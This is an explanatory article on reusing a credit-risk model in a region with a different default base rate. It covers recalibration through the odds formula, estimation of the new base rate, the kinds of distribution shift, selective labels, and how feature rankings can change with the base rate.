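# Moving a risk model between regions with different base rates: borrowed feature rankings in lending and eligibility decisions

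## Risk scores, base rates and the ways of borrowing a model

Credit scoring uses records of past loans to estimate how likely a new applicant is to default, or fail to repay as agreed. Public agencies use similar models to look for benefit claims that do not meet the rules, and some courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. All these models depend on past cases with known outcomes. Those cases often come from a different population than the current applicants, because the lender or agency has moved somewhere it has little history.

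The example here is an invented lender with ten years of records from a large northern region, covering 100,000 finished loans, of which 10,000 ended in default. It is now opening branches in a smaller southern region, where other banks report that about a quarter of comparable loans default. The lender has made only 600 loans in the south, most with a year or more still to run. It has a good model for the north and must decide how much of it to use in the south.

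The base rate is the share of a population that has the predicted outcome, so it is 10% in the north and 25% in the south. The model comes from the north, the source population, and the lender means to use it in the south, the target population. Throughout, the outcome coded 1 is the bad one (default, ineligibility, reoffending), and a "flagged" person is someone whom the lender refuses or the agency investigates.

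A feature is any recorded fact about an applicant that can go into the model, such as income, years in the present job or a late payment in the past year. Modellers may start with hundreds of candidate features and keep a small group, according to *Scoring and Modeling*, a 2007 chapter of the manual that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, wrote for its examiners. To choose which features to keep, they need a feature ranking, which is a list of features ordered by how well they predict the outcome.

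CGAP's *Scoring The Next Breakthrough in Microcredit* (2003), an introduction for managers of small-loan institutions, gives figures from a large Latin American lender that illustrate the idea with two features. The lender counted a loan as bad if it had one spell of 30 days in arrears or if its instalments were at least seven days late on average. Of 200,181 loans, 31,964 were bad, a base rate of 16%. The rate was 19.3% for first loans and 13.9% for renewals, and 19.1% for men and 14.7% for women. The gap is a little wider for type of loan than for gender, so type of loan ranks higher by this crude measure. A more careful ranking would measure what each feature adds once the others are already in the model.

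The model weighs the chosen features together and returns a risk score, an estimate of the probability of the outcome for one person. A common tool in lending is logistic regression, which defines the score p by

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_d x_d

Here the x's are the applicant's features, b₁ to b_d are their weights, and b₀, the intercept, is a constant that goes into every applicant's score alike. The cut-off is the risk score above which the lender refuses. (Commercial scores such as FICO run the other way, with high numbers for low risk.)

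### Ranking accuracy and calibration

Four people apply in the south, and the lender scores them with the northern model. Suppose someone could also look up how often applicants exactly like each of them default in the south.

| Applicant | Risk score from the northern model | Share of such applicants who default in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4% | 11% |
| Bruno | 10% | 25% |
| Carla | 25% | 50% |
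| Davi | 40% | 67% |

The predicted risks put the applicants in the right order, with Davi the highest and Ana the lowest, but the values are far off. With a cut-off of 20%, the lender accepts Bruno, whose real risk is 25%, though it would have refused him had it known. It is right to accept Ana, but the interest rate it charges her covers less than half of her risk.

Ranking accuracy, which statisticians call AUC, is the chance that a random defaulter has a higher risk score than a random repayer. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose Bruno and Davi default while Ana and Carla repay. That gives four pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, and the model puts every pair except Bruno and Carla in the right order. The ranking accuracy is therefore 0.75 for both columns, because they put the four people in the same order.

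A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 10% of people with a score of 10% should default. The northern model is not calibrated in the south. A model that gave every southern applicant a score of 25% would have the opposite problem. It would be well calibrated, because a quarter of them default, but its ranking accuracy would be 0.5, so it would be useless for choosing among them.

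According to the FDIC chapter, a score's ranking of borrowers will generally hold from one market to the next, while the odds of a bad account at each score vary. In its example, the general tables predict 1 bad account in 20 at a given score, but the bank finds 5 in 20. This generalization is a supervisor's rule of thumb rather than a measured result. The chapter also warns banks against using models built solely on prime borrowers for subprime ones.

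### Why lenders and agencies borrow

Building a southern model from scratch would avoid these problems, but it would take more defaults than the lender is likely to have. According to the FDIC, a development sample normally holds at least 1,000 good and 1,000 bad accounts, along with about 750 rejected applicants. At a base rate of 25%, the lender needs about 4,000 finished loans to collect 1,000 bad ones, but it has only 600 southern loans, which will yield perhaps 150.

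The outcomes will also arrive late. A FICO score predicts serious delinquency in the 24 months after scoring, so a lender that copied this definition would wait two years to learn the outcome of a loan made today. Accion's *Credit Scoring* (2024), a guide from a nonprofit that supports small-loan institutions, recommends at least two years of history before a lender builds its own score. It assumes that new institutions and new products will use a generic score until then. The problem definition in *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025), a technical paper, assumes that the outcome in the target population "becomes known only with delay or not at all".

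Cost is another reason to borrow a model. A generic scorecard is one scoring model that several lenders, regions or countries share. Open Risk Manual's *Generic Credit Scorecard* lists small institutions that lack the resources to develop their own model among the usual users. These lenders have many sellers to choose from. *Cracking the Credit Code* (Singhal and ElShazly, 2026) mapped 448 firms that score credit with unconventional data such as mobile-money records. Among those that develop their own scores, 60% offer scoring and lending software to financial partners.

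Public agencies have a further reason for the shortage, because an office that checks benefit claims learns whether a claim was valid only by investigating it, which takes staff time. Lenders likewise can't observe whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for data in which outcomes are visible only for people accepted or selected by an earlier decision. The northern records therefore cover only accepted applicants, and a model fitted to them may be inaccurate for other northerners even before it is used in another region.

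### Three ways in which two populations can differ

How reliable the northern model is in the south depends on how the two regions differ, which a single feature can illustrate. Of every 1,000 northern applicants, 100 default and 900 repay. Sixty of the defaulters and 180 of the repayers had a late payment in the year before they applied. Of these 240 late payers, 60 (25%) default. Of the other 760 applicants, 40 (about 5%) default.

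| | Applicants with a late payment | Default rate with a late payment | Default rate without one | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 24% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| South, base-rate shift | 30% | 50% | 14% | 25% |
| South, covariate shift | 60% | 25% | 5% | 17% |
| South, relationship shift | 30% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

In a base-rate shift, the share of borrowers who default changes, but defaulters and repayers each have the same mix of features as before. In the south, 60% of defaulters and 20% of repayers still have a late payment, but a larger share of borrowers default. This is also called label shift or prior probability shift. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) defines it as a change in the shares of the classes with the features of each class held fixed. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) gives the example of a disease whose symptoms stay the same while the proportion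 of people who have it changes.

Under this shift, a rule that flags every late payer has the same true positive rate in both regions (it flags 60% of actual defaulters) and the same false positive rate (it flags 20% of actual repayers). This is why some fairness measures stay the same when the base rate changes, while others, as *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) shows, can drift. The share of flagged people who would have defaulted does change, from one in four in the north to one in two in the south.

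The assumption of prior probability shift fits lending less well than medicine. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) notes that it suits cases where belonging to a class causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms, but a default next year does not cause a late payment last year. Application fraud is probably the best match in lending, because a person who never means to repay has that intention before filling in the form, and the form shows traces of it. For ordinary default, the assumption is an approximation that may or may not be close.

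Covariate shift is a change in the mix of applicants that doesn't change the risk of a person with given features. Suppose the southern branches attract people whom other banks have turned away, so that 60% of applicants have a late payment. Late payers still have a 25% risk and everyone else a 5% risk. The base rate rises to 17%, but every score from the northern model is still correct. A higher base rate therefore doesn't prove that the scores need raising, and a lender that raised them here would make correct scores too high. The model's average performance can still fall. Ulichney and Coston (2026) point out in *Beyond the Training Distribution* that a model with its largest errors in one part of the feature space will do worse wherever more applicants come from that part.

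With relationship shift, the risk of a person with given features changes because the features mean something different. In the north, most borrowers draw a monthly wage, and a late payment is a sign of trouble. Suppose that in the south most borrowers live off a harvest, and nearly everybody who pays late in spring has caught up by autumn. Late payers there default no more often than others do. Late payment then no longer helps predict default, and a model that relies on it will rank people badly. Adjusting the model's probabilities cannot fix this. Credit-risk specialists usually call it concept shift or concept drift. The validation procedure in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) counts as drift any loss of performance that a changed mix of applicants cannot explain.

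The last row of the table has the same base rate and share of late payers as the base-rate shift row. A lender that knew only those two figures could not tell whether its model needed new probabilities or had to be replaced. Now suppose the lender knows even less: it has no southern outcomes and sees only that 30% of southern applicants have a late payment. The southern base rate is 25% if the cause is a base-rate shift, but about 11% if it is a covariate shift. Both explanations fit the applications perfectly, and more applications of the same kind would not help the lender choose between them. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes more generally that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of shift.

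Selective labels can also be mistaken for a relationship shift. If northern loan officers accepted late payers only when a relative guaranteed the loan, the 25% default rate in the northern records applies only to late payers with guarantors. Southern officers who ask for no guarantor will see a higher rate, even though late payment has the same relationship to default in both regions. A real move between regions may well involve all of these problems.

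### Four levels of borrowing

*Transfer Learning Using Logistic Regression in Credit Scoring* (Beninel, Bouaguel and Belmufti, 2012) sets out options for a bank that knows its own customers well but has few records of non-customers who apply for loans. The options range from keeping the old equation unchanged to re-estimating all of it. Three of the four levels below correspond to options in this range, and the fourth goes a step beyond it.

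A lender borrows most when it takes the whole northern model, including its features, weights and intercept, and estimates nothing in the south. Beninel and colleagues say that banks generally do this with outsiders, and the buyer of a generic scorecard does it on the first day. It is sound if the only change is a covariate shift and the model was already accurate for all kinds of applicant. Supervisors are wary of it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that using a model beyond its intended purpose brings additional uncertainty and risk.

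The next level, recalibration, keeps the model but corrects its probability scale. In the simplest version, the lender changes only the intercept, a single number that raises or lowers everyone's score together. Under a pure base-rate shift, the lender can calculate the change from the two base rates alone. If the model's scores are too spread out or too bunched for the new population, a fuller version also multiplies all the weights by a common factor. Neither version changes who ranks above whom, provided that the factor is positive. Medical researchers face the same problem when a risk model moves between hospitals, and *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* states that recalibration does not change discrimination, the medical word for ranking accuracy. Recalibration would be enough for Ana, Bruno, Carla and Davi, but not for the harvest region.

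At the third level, called refitting, the lender keeps the list of features and estimates new weights for them on southern data. This is the natural response when a feature matters more or less in the new region than in the old. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guideline for medical researchers, says that they may have to re-estimate the effects of individual predictors where those effects differ between the two samples. The drawback is that the lender has more numbers to estimate. With 20 features, a complete refit requires 21, compared with one for a corrected intercept. Refitting can reduce the weight on late payments to zero, but it cannot add a feature that the northern ranking left out, such as the month when the applicant's main crop is harvested.

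Only the lowest level allows that. The northern ranking is then a starting guess about which features deserve attention, and the lender may move a feature up or down, drop it or add another if southern outcomes justify the change. The lender keeps the guess unchanged if there are no southern outcomes, and the guess hardly matters if there are many thousands. The approach is most useful between these extremes, when there are too few local data to search through hundreds of features but enough to be worth using.

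*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) matches recalibration to a shift in the base rate or the probability scale, and retraining to a change in the relationship, as the southern examples suggest. *Learning from drops*, a review of prediction models in cancer care, adds the amount of local data as a second consideration, since every further step means more to estimate. The two considerations can conflict. A relationship shift calls for the most rebuilding, but a lender with 150 southern defaults can correct one intercept with fair confidence and 21 weights with much less.

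## What a different base rate does to a transferred classifier

If two populations differ only in their base rate, a lender can correct a borrowed model with a single number. The number comes from Bayes' rule and is easiest to find in odds. The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, so a risk of 10% means odds of 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. For an applicant with features x, Bayes' rule gives

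odds of default given x = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [share of defaulters with x / share of repayers with x]

The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical these features are of defaulters than of repayers. In a pure base-rate shift it is the same in both populations, because defaulters and repayers each keep their mix of features. Write s for the base rate in the source and t for the base rate in the target. Dividing the target odds by the source odds cancels the likelihood ratio and leaves

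k = [t / (1 − t)] / [s / (1 − s)]

The constant k does not depend on x, so it multiplies every applicant's odds by the same amount. A logistic model predicts the logarithm of the odds, so multiplying the odds by k adds log k to the prediction. The lender therefore adds log k to the intercept b₀ and does not change the weights.

Suppose that 5% of borrowers default in the source and 15% in the target. Then k is 0.176/0.0526, or 3.35, and log k is 1.21. An applicant whom the old model scores at 10% has odds of 0.111, which become 0.373, a risk of 27%. (The southern risks of Ana, Bruno, Carla and Davi follow the same rule, with k = 3, because their base rate goes from 10% to 25%.)

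The odds formula turns a score of 40% into 69%. Multiplying the score by three, because the base rate has tripled, would give an impossible 120%. Weiss and Provost warn against this mistake in *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2003) and measure how much the proper correction helps. They trained classification trees on samples with equal numbers of both classes and tested them on data with the natural proportions. Over 26 data sets, the correction cut the error rate by 10.6% in relative terms, and it did harm in only one. Weiss and Provost had created the difference in base rates themselves, by sampling, so the assumption behind the formula was true by design. A lender that moves to a new region can't be sure that it holds there.

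### Cut-offs and the meaning of a flag

A lender usually sets its cut-off by weighing the cost of a default against the earnings from a repaid loan. If a default costs nine times what a repaid loan earns, lending breaks even at a risk of 10%, wherever the borrower lives. A lender that corrects the scores can therefore keep its 10% cut-off. If it leaves the scores uncorrected, it has to find the old score that corresponds to a real risk of 10%. Dividing the break-even odds of 0.111 by 3.35 gives odds of 0.033, or a score of 3.2%. A lender that does neither, and keeps refusing applicants at an old score of 10%, will accept some whose real risk is as high as 27%. The lower cut-off on old scores means refusing a larger share of actual repayers than in the source region.

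An applicant flagged by the late-payment rule, which flags 60% of defaulters and 20% of repayers, is more likely to default where the base rate is higher. Among 1,000 source applicants, the rule flags 30 of 50 defaulters and 190 of 950 repayers, so 14% of those flagged are defaulters. Among 1,000 target applicants, it flags 90 of 150 defaulters and 170 of 850 repayers, and 35% of those flagged are defaulters. The share of applicants flagged rises only from 22% to 26%, so a manager who watches the refusal rate would see little sign that the default rate had tripled.

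The same effect is more severe when a classifier moves to a population where the outcome is rare. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives an example from outside lending, testing one detector on three pools of data. In two of the pools, 100% and 82% of cases were positive, and on average 95.5% of the detector's flags were correct. In the third, only 10.5% of cases were positive, and 18.3% of the flags were correct. Bayes' rule gives 17.7% for the third pool. That calculation used the pool's own base rate and true positive rate, so it confirms the arithmetic but isn't a forecast made in advance.

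### Estimating the base rate without outcomes

The correction needs a value for t, which other banks or a credit bureau sometimes publish. If no published value exists, a lender can estimate t from the applications alone, provided it assumes a pure base-rate shift.

The simpler method starts from the share of people whom the classifier flags. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, gave it error bounds and a modern form, though they acknowledge forerunners in epidemiology from the 1960s. It uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier flags actual defaulters and actual repayers. Under a base-rate shift those two rates carry over from source to target, so

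share flagged in the target = true positive rate × t + false positive rate × (1 − t)

and t is the only unknown. Suppose the lender measures the two rates on source loans that it kept out of the model-building, and gets 0.6 and 0.2. It then runs the classifier on 2,000 target applications and flags 520 of them, or 26%. Solving 0.26 = 0.6t + 0.2(1 − t) gives t = 0.06/0.4 = 15%.

Lipton and colleagues write this as a set of linear equations for any number of classes and solve for each class's weight. In the example, the weights are 3 for defaulters (15/5) and 0.89 for repayers (85/95), and their ratio is again k. The lender can also retrain its model on the source records using these weights, so that each defaulter counts three times.

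The method doesn't need calibrated scores, but every class in the target must occur in the source, and the classifier must flag defaulters and repayers at different rates. In practice the difference has to be large, because dividing by a small difference magnifies sampling error. With 2,000 applications, chance can move the share flagged by about two percentage points either way. Dividing by the difference of 0.4 turns that into five points, so the estimate of 15% means somewhere between 10% and 20%. A weak classifier that flagged 30% of defaulters and 20% of repayers would have a difference of only 0.1 and a margin of about 18 points, which is too wide to be useful. Reducing each score to a yes or a no also loses some precision. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) also describes a soft version that uses the predicted probabilities instead.

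The other method is older and works directly on the scores. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use expectation-maximisation, a general technique for data with a missing part, which here is the outcomes. It goes as follows:

1. Take the source base rate, 5%, as the first guess for t.
2. Correct every target applicant's score with the odds formula, using the current guess.
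3. Average the corrected scores and make that average the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops moving.

Saerens and colleagues' neural network needed at most five rounds on simulated data, but a weaker model can need far more. The late-payment rule gives only two scores, 13.6% for late payers and 2.6% for everyone else. If 26% of target applicants are late payers, the estimated base rate is 5.4% after one round, 5.9% after two and 9.6% after ten, and it eventually converges to 15%. A lender that stopped after five rounds would report 7%.

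Saerens and colleagues assume that the scores are close to the real probabilities in the source, that each class keeps its mix of features, and that there are enough new cases. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) is stricter about the scores, noting that convergence to the true rate requires a completely calibrated classifier. It also reports that expectation-maximisation, after a suitable calibration step, has outperformed the confusion-matrix estimators in experiments.

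The estimates can still be noticeably wrong. Saerens and colleagues trained their network on equal numbers of two classes and applied it to simulated data in which the true rate was 10%. Expectation-maximisation estimated the rate at 14.7% on average, and the confusion matrix method at 18.1%. On a real diabetes data set with a true rate of 20%, the estimates were 24.8% and 31.3%. Adjusting with the expectation-maximisation estimate still raised accuracy on the diabetes data from 67.4% to 76.3%, compared with 78.3% using the true rate. A lender that uses its scores to set interest rates needs a more accurate estimate than one that only approves or rejects applications. If it believes t is 20% when the true value is 15%, it will adjust an old score of 10% to 35% instead of 27%.

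Both methods also depend on how well the source classifier works in the target, and it has worked poorly in verbal autopsy, a well-studied field in which a computer infers the cause of a death from an interview with the family. *Regularized Bayesian transfer learning for population-level etiological distributions* (Datta, Fiksel and colleagues, 2018) reports on two such programs that were trained on child deaths outside Tanzania and tested on Tanzanian deaths with known causes. Some misclassification rates reached 60% or more. The paper's remedy is to re-estimate the confusion matrix from a small set of local deaths with known causes, perhaps 20 to 100, before solving for the rate of each cause. In the lending example, if the rule flags 22% of repayers in the target but the lender assumes 20%, the lender will estimate a base rate of 15% when the true rate is 10.5%.

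A lender with some finished loans in the target region can use an even simpler method and count the defaults. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) takes this approach with a medical model. It adjusts the model's intercept so that the average corrected score in a small pilot sample equals the rate observed there. With 300 finished loans, the estimated default rate is accurate to within about four percentage points, slightly better than the estimate from 2,000 applications in the example above. The estimate doesn't depend on why the rate changed, but the 300 borrowers must be typical of future applicants.

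### Testing a model over a range of base rates

Since t is uncertain, a lender should know how its model would perform at several values of t. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find this from source data. The method reweights the test cases to the target's proportions, corrects each score with the odds formula, and then counts the right decisions, giving more serious mistakes more weight. It repeats this over a range of plausible base rates and averages the results.

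The range of possible base rates can affect which loans the lender should make. Suppose the lender uses only the late-payment feature and refuses anyone whose risk is above 10%. At any base rate between 4% and 18%, the best policy is to refuse late payers and accept everyone else. Above 18%, even applicants without a late payment have a risk of more than 10%, so the lender should refuse everyone. The lender's estimate of 10% to 20% includes base rates on both sides of 18%, so it doesn't settle which policy is best.

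Ranking accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is the same at every base rate. Flores and colleagues show that, for a calibrated model, ranking accuracy is an average over base rates too, but the model's own scores determine which base rates count and how much, so two models can be averaged over different ranges. In their example of predicting death in intensive care, the scores ranked African American patients more accurately than white patients but were badly miscalibrated for them. They caution that the public sample they used is too small to support conclusions about the full data. Their method also takes the range of base rates as given, so an error in the range directly affects the result.

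*Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) recommends publishing three figures for a classifier: its performance on a balanced test set, on a test set with the expected base rate, and in service. For a model that looks for underwater waves in satellite images, the test at the expected base rate gave 0.927, but the share of correct flags in service was 0.794. Matching the base rate addresses one known reason that tests overstate performance, but others evidently remained.

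### When the cause is something else

Everything so far has assumed a base-rate shift. The table below describes a model with three possible scores and three ways the target region could reach the same 15% base rate.

| | Share of applicants scored 2%, 10% and 30% | Their real risks |
|---|---|---|
| Source, base rate 5% | 75%, 20%, 5% | 2%, 10%, 30% |
| Target, base-rate shift | 70%, 22%, 8% | 6%, 27%, 59% |
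| Target, covariate shift | 25%, 40%, 35% | 2%, 10%, 30% |
| Target, relationship shift | 70%, 22%, 8% | 12%, 25%, 14% |

The correction gives exactly the right risks under the base-rate shift. Under the covariate shift, it raises a score of 10% to 27%, even though the person's real risk is still 10%. With the usual cut-off and a model with finer scores, the lender would then reject everyone whose real risk is between 3.2% and 10%, though it could profitably accept all of them.

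The lender could catch the mistake in this case because the corrected scores average 33%, more than twice the rate they are meant to match. The error is even more obvious with the confusion-matrix method. A rule that flags scores of 10% and above flags 70% of source defaulters, 23% of source repayers and 75% of these target applicants, so solving for t gives a default rate of 111%. A milder covariate shift would produce a wrong but believable answer, as with the southern applicants whose late payments were consistent with a base rate of either 25% or 11%.

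Under the relationship shift, no single constant corrects the old model's odds. The odds are multiplied by 6.7 for people scored at 2%, by 3 for those scored at 10%, and by about 0.4 for those scored at 30%. The people with the highest old scores are now at lower risk than the middle group.

In a less drastic version, the model remains sound within each group, but the groups' base rates change by different amounts. *A generalized approach to label shift* gives a medical example in which a disease becomes more common among older people and rarer among younger ones, while the overall rate stays the same. The formula then gives k = 1, which means no correction, although both groups need one. A lender that knows each applicant's group can use a separate k for each group. In a region with both wage earners and farmers, this may be a better first attempt than a single k if there is enough data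 to estimate both groups' base rates.

As in the south, the lender can't tell from the base rate alone which row of the table applies, and adding the applications helps only a little. The average uncorrected score is 6% in the base-rate row and 15% in the covariate row, so if the lender trusts the 15% figure, a low average rules out a pure covariate shift. But the applications in the relationship row are identical to those in the base-rate row, so the lender needs outcomes to distinguish the two. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested the extreme case on models for tabular data by switching the outcome labels around and leaving the features unchanged. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of ten data sets, the monitor, which didn't use outcomes, did practically no better than it had with no shift. Real regions seldom differ that much, but smaller changes of this kind also leave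 the inputs the same, so a monitor that uses only inputs can't detect them.

Knowing the target rate exactly is also not enough to correct individual risks. In *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers*, Dirk Tasche works through an example with a 17-grade rating scale, a source default rate of 1% and a known target rate of 5%. He chose a mix of target borrowers that a base-rate shift alone could not produce. The odds formula then gave an average risk of 6% instead of 5%. Seven other corrections gave averages at or very near 5% but disagreed about individual borrowers. The ranking accuracy implied by their risk estimates ranged from 0.80, the same as in the source, to 0.95. Tasche prefers methods that hold ranking accuracy at its source value. This is a reasonable default for a bank that must not understate its risks, but it assumes that ranking accuracy stays the same, and a relationship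 shift would break that assumption.

Once outcomes are known, the lender can test for each cause in turn. The procedure in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* tests first for a change in the mix of borrowers and then for covariate shift. Shoeibi and colleagues check ranking and the probability scale separately.

### When the reported base rate is wrong

The 15% may be a poor measurement because the target banks' records also have selective labels, showing defaults only among applicants who received loans. If the banks refused their riskiest applicants, the default rate they report is lower than the rate among everyone who applied. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) notes the same gap in courts, which learn whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if a judge grants it.

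How much lower depends on the refused applicants, whose outcomes nobody observed. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) sets a limit on how far their odds of default may differ from those of accepted applicants with the same features. Suppose that all applicants look alike on paper, that the other banks accept 60 out of every 100, and that 15% of those accepted default. If the odds among the refused could be anything from half to twice as high, their default rate lies between 8% and 26%, and the rate for all 100 lies between 12% and 19%. An old score of 10% then corresponds to a risk between 23% and 34%. Data on more loans of the same kind would not narrow that range. The lender also cannot determine the limit from its records, so it has to justify the limit with outside knowledge or extra outcomes.

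The source rate has the same defect, since the 5% also comes from accepted borrowers. If the source lender screened strictly and the target banks hardly screened, part of k reflects the difference in screening.

Selection can also change which model looks best. Mansouri used 2012 records from LendingClub, an American online lender, covering 53,367 issued loans and 337,277 rejected applications. He compared three models by their average squared error on the worst 5% of predictions. A logistic model that gave defaults double weight did best on the issued loans, with an error of 0.66. When he extended the comparison to all applicants, the same model did worst, at 0.81, even under the mild assumption that rejected applicants default as often as accepted ones with the same features. This result relies heavily on extrapolation, because three-quarters of the applicants were of a kind that LendingClub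 almost never funded.

Mansouri checked his method against known answers by hiding the outcomes of more than half of the issued loans, chosen so that the hidden loans had three times the odds of default. An analyst who ignored the selection would have named the wrong model in 16 of 120 comparisons. Allowing for the factor of three removed all the wrong answers but left 83 comparisons undecided.

Lenders have long tried to improve on bounds with methods called reject inference. One approach looks for a feature that predicts repayment but did not affect the decision to accept. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, re-examined a study he had co-written in 2013 that used this approach. A German bank had received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. The original study had relied on the number of months at the current address. Bücker found that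 this feature had hardly affected acceptance, as the approach requires, but was also such a poor predictor of default that it carried almost no information about the refused applicants. None of the bank's other 12 features would have worked. He found the same with LendingClub's 2014 applications, and he thinks the problem is general, because a lender that scores people well will already be using whatever predicts repayment. In the LendingClub data, 66% of the declined applicants had a lower credit score than any funded borrower, so there were no comparable loans to learn from for most of the people LendingClub declined.

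Obtaining actual outcomes for some of the missing cases helps more than using a more sophisticated correction, and which cases are chosen matters. In Mansouri's masked data, recovering a random 16% of the hidden outcomes removed 16% of the ambiguity about a model's worst errors, while recovering the 16% that mattered most removed 61%. A lender might get such outcomes from a credit bureau, if the people it refused borrowed elsewhere, or by accepting a few applicants it would normally refuse.

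Differing definitions of default cause a more ordinary error. If the source lender counts a loan as bad after 90 days of arrears and the target banks count from 30 days, their 15% rate might be only 8% on the source lender's definition. The constant k would then be 1.65, and an old score of 10% would become 16%. In medicine, Altman (2026), in *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, had the same problem when comparing two archives of heart recordings. A rare condition was twice as common in one as in the other, 0.32% against 0.16%, but Altman could not tell whether the patients differed or only the labelling. The time allowed for loans to default matters too, because six-month-old loans have had little chance to go bad. Before computing k, a lender should recount both rates using the same definition of default and the same period after each loan is made.

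## When a feature ranking holds in another population

A lender that builds a new model for the south, instead of correcting the northern one, has to choose which applicant features to use. Its only full ranking of features comes from the north. Whether that ranking holds in the south depends first on how the lender made it.

Suppose a model has room for only one of two yes-or-no features. Feature A, say a bounced cheque in the past month, is present in 30% of defaulters and 2% of repayers. Feature B, say a loan from another lender, is present in 80% of defaulters and 35% of repayers. Under a base-rate shift, these four percentages are the same in every region. The table shows both features' scores on six common criteria at two base rates.

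| Criterion | A at 5% | B at 5% | A at 30% | B at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy (AUC) | 0.64 | 0.725 | 0.64 | 0.725 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Information value | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.118 | 0.129 |
| Correlation with default | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Classification error (lower is better) | 5% | 5% | 22% | 30% |

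The top three criteria compare defaulters with repayers and do not depend on how many there are of each. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap, over all cut-offs, between the share of defaulters and the share of repayers above the cut-off. A yes-or-no feature has only one such gap, and its ranking accuracy is 0.5 plus half that gap. Information value, which is popular with scorecard builders, is the sum of (share of defaulters − share of repayers) × ln(share of defaulters / share of repayers) over the feature's values. B ranks first on all three criteria at any base rate.

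Mutual information measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the outcome, which depends on how much uncertainty there was to begin with. At a 5% base rate, a bounced cheque raises an applicant's risk of default to 44%, while a loan elsewhere raises it only to 11%, so the bounced cheque is more informative. At 30%, not having a loan elsewhere becomes informative, because it lowers the risk to 12% and applies to just over half of applicants, whereas only a tenth have a bounced cheque. The order changes at a base rate between 20% and 21%. A lender using mutual information would therefore rank bounced cheques first in the north, where 10% of applicants default, and loans elsewhere first in the south, where 25% do, although neither feature has changed.

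By correlation, A ranks above B until the base rate reaches about 32%. By classification error, the two features tie at a base rate of 5%, because even an applicant with a bounced cheque is more likely to repay than not, so the best rule with either feature is to accept everyone. At 30%, A ranks higher by classification error, but B ranks higher by mutual information. Above 40%, B ranks higher by classification error.

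*A Semidefinite Programming Based Search Strategy for Feature Selection with Mutual Information* (2014) describes mutual information as robust, to some extent, to unequal class sizes. It is robust in that it still detects features associated with the rare class when classification error detects none, as in the 5% columns, but the order of the features can still change with the base rate.

The top three criteria are also stable only under base-rate shift. In the covariate-shift version of the south, where 60% of applicants have a late payment, the ranking accuracy of late payment falls from 0.70 to 0.67. If every southern applicant had a late payment, it would fall to 0.5.

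A feature ranking can change between populations even when the likelihood ratios stay the same, because it also depends on how common each feature value is. The odds correction of the previous section needs only the likelihood ratio to carry over, an assumption that *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* calls "invariant density ratio" and treats as a slight generalisation of base-rate shift. Take a feature with three values whose likelihood ratios are 3, 1 and 1/3. If 10%, 60% and 30% of repayers have these values, the feature's ranking accuracy is 0.66. If the shares are 20%, 20% and 60%, it is 0.74. The same constant k would correct the scores in both cases, but the feature could rank higher in the second.

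### The Neyman-Pearson criterion

A lender may care more about accuracy at the cut-off it will use than about accuracy over all cut-offs. The Neyman-Pearson criterion sets a limit on the share of repayers the lender is willing to refuse by mistake, then ranks features by the share of defaulters each misses at that limit. With a limit of 5%, A catches 30% of defaulters, while B is nearly useless because refusing everyone who has it would mean refusing 35% of repayers. With a limit of 35%, B catches 80% of defaulters and is clearly better.

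Li, Chen and Tong (2019) proved in *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* that a ranking by this criterion can be correct even if the proportion of defaulters is much higher or lower in the sample than in the population. Their theorem assumes that the features differ by some minimum margin in the share of defaulters they miss, that the distributions are reasonably smooth, and that each class has enough cases to keep the estimation error below half that margin. Under these conditions, the sample ranking matches the true ranking with high probability. This works because the limit depends only on repayers, the score depends only on defaulters, and the method estimates the two distributions separately. A ranking by classification error has no such guarantee unless the analyst knows the true proportions and includes them in the calculation.

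The method can require many cases. With a 5% limit and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the method needs at least 59 repayers set aside just to choose the cut-off. One term in the error bound also shrinks so slowly that halving it takes 16 times as many cases.

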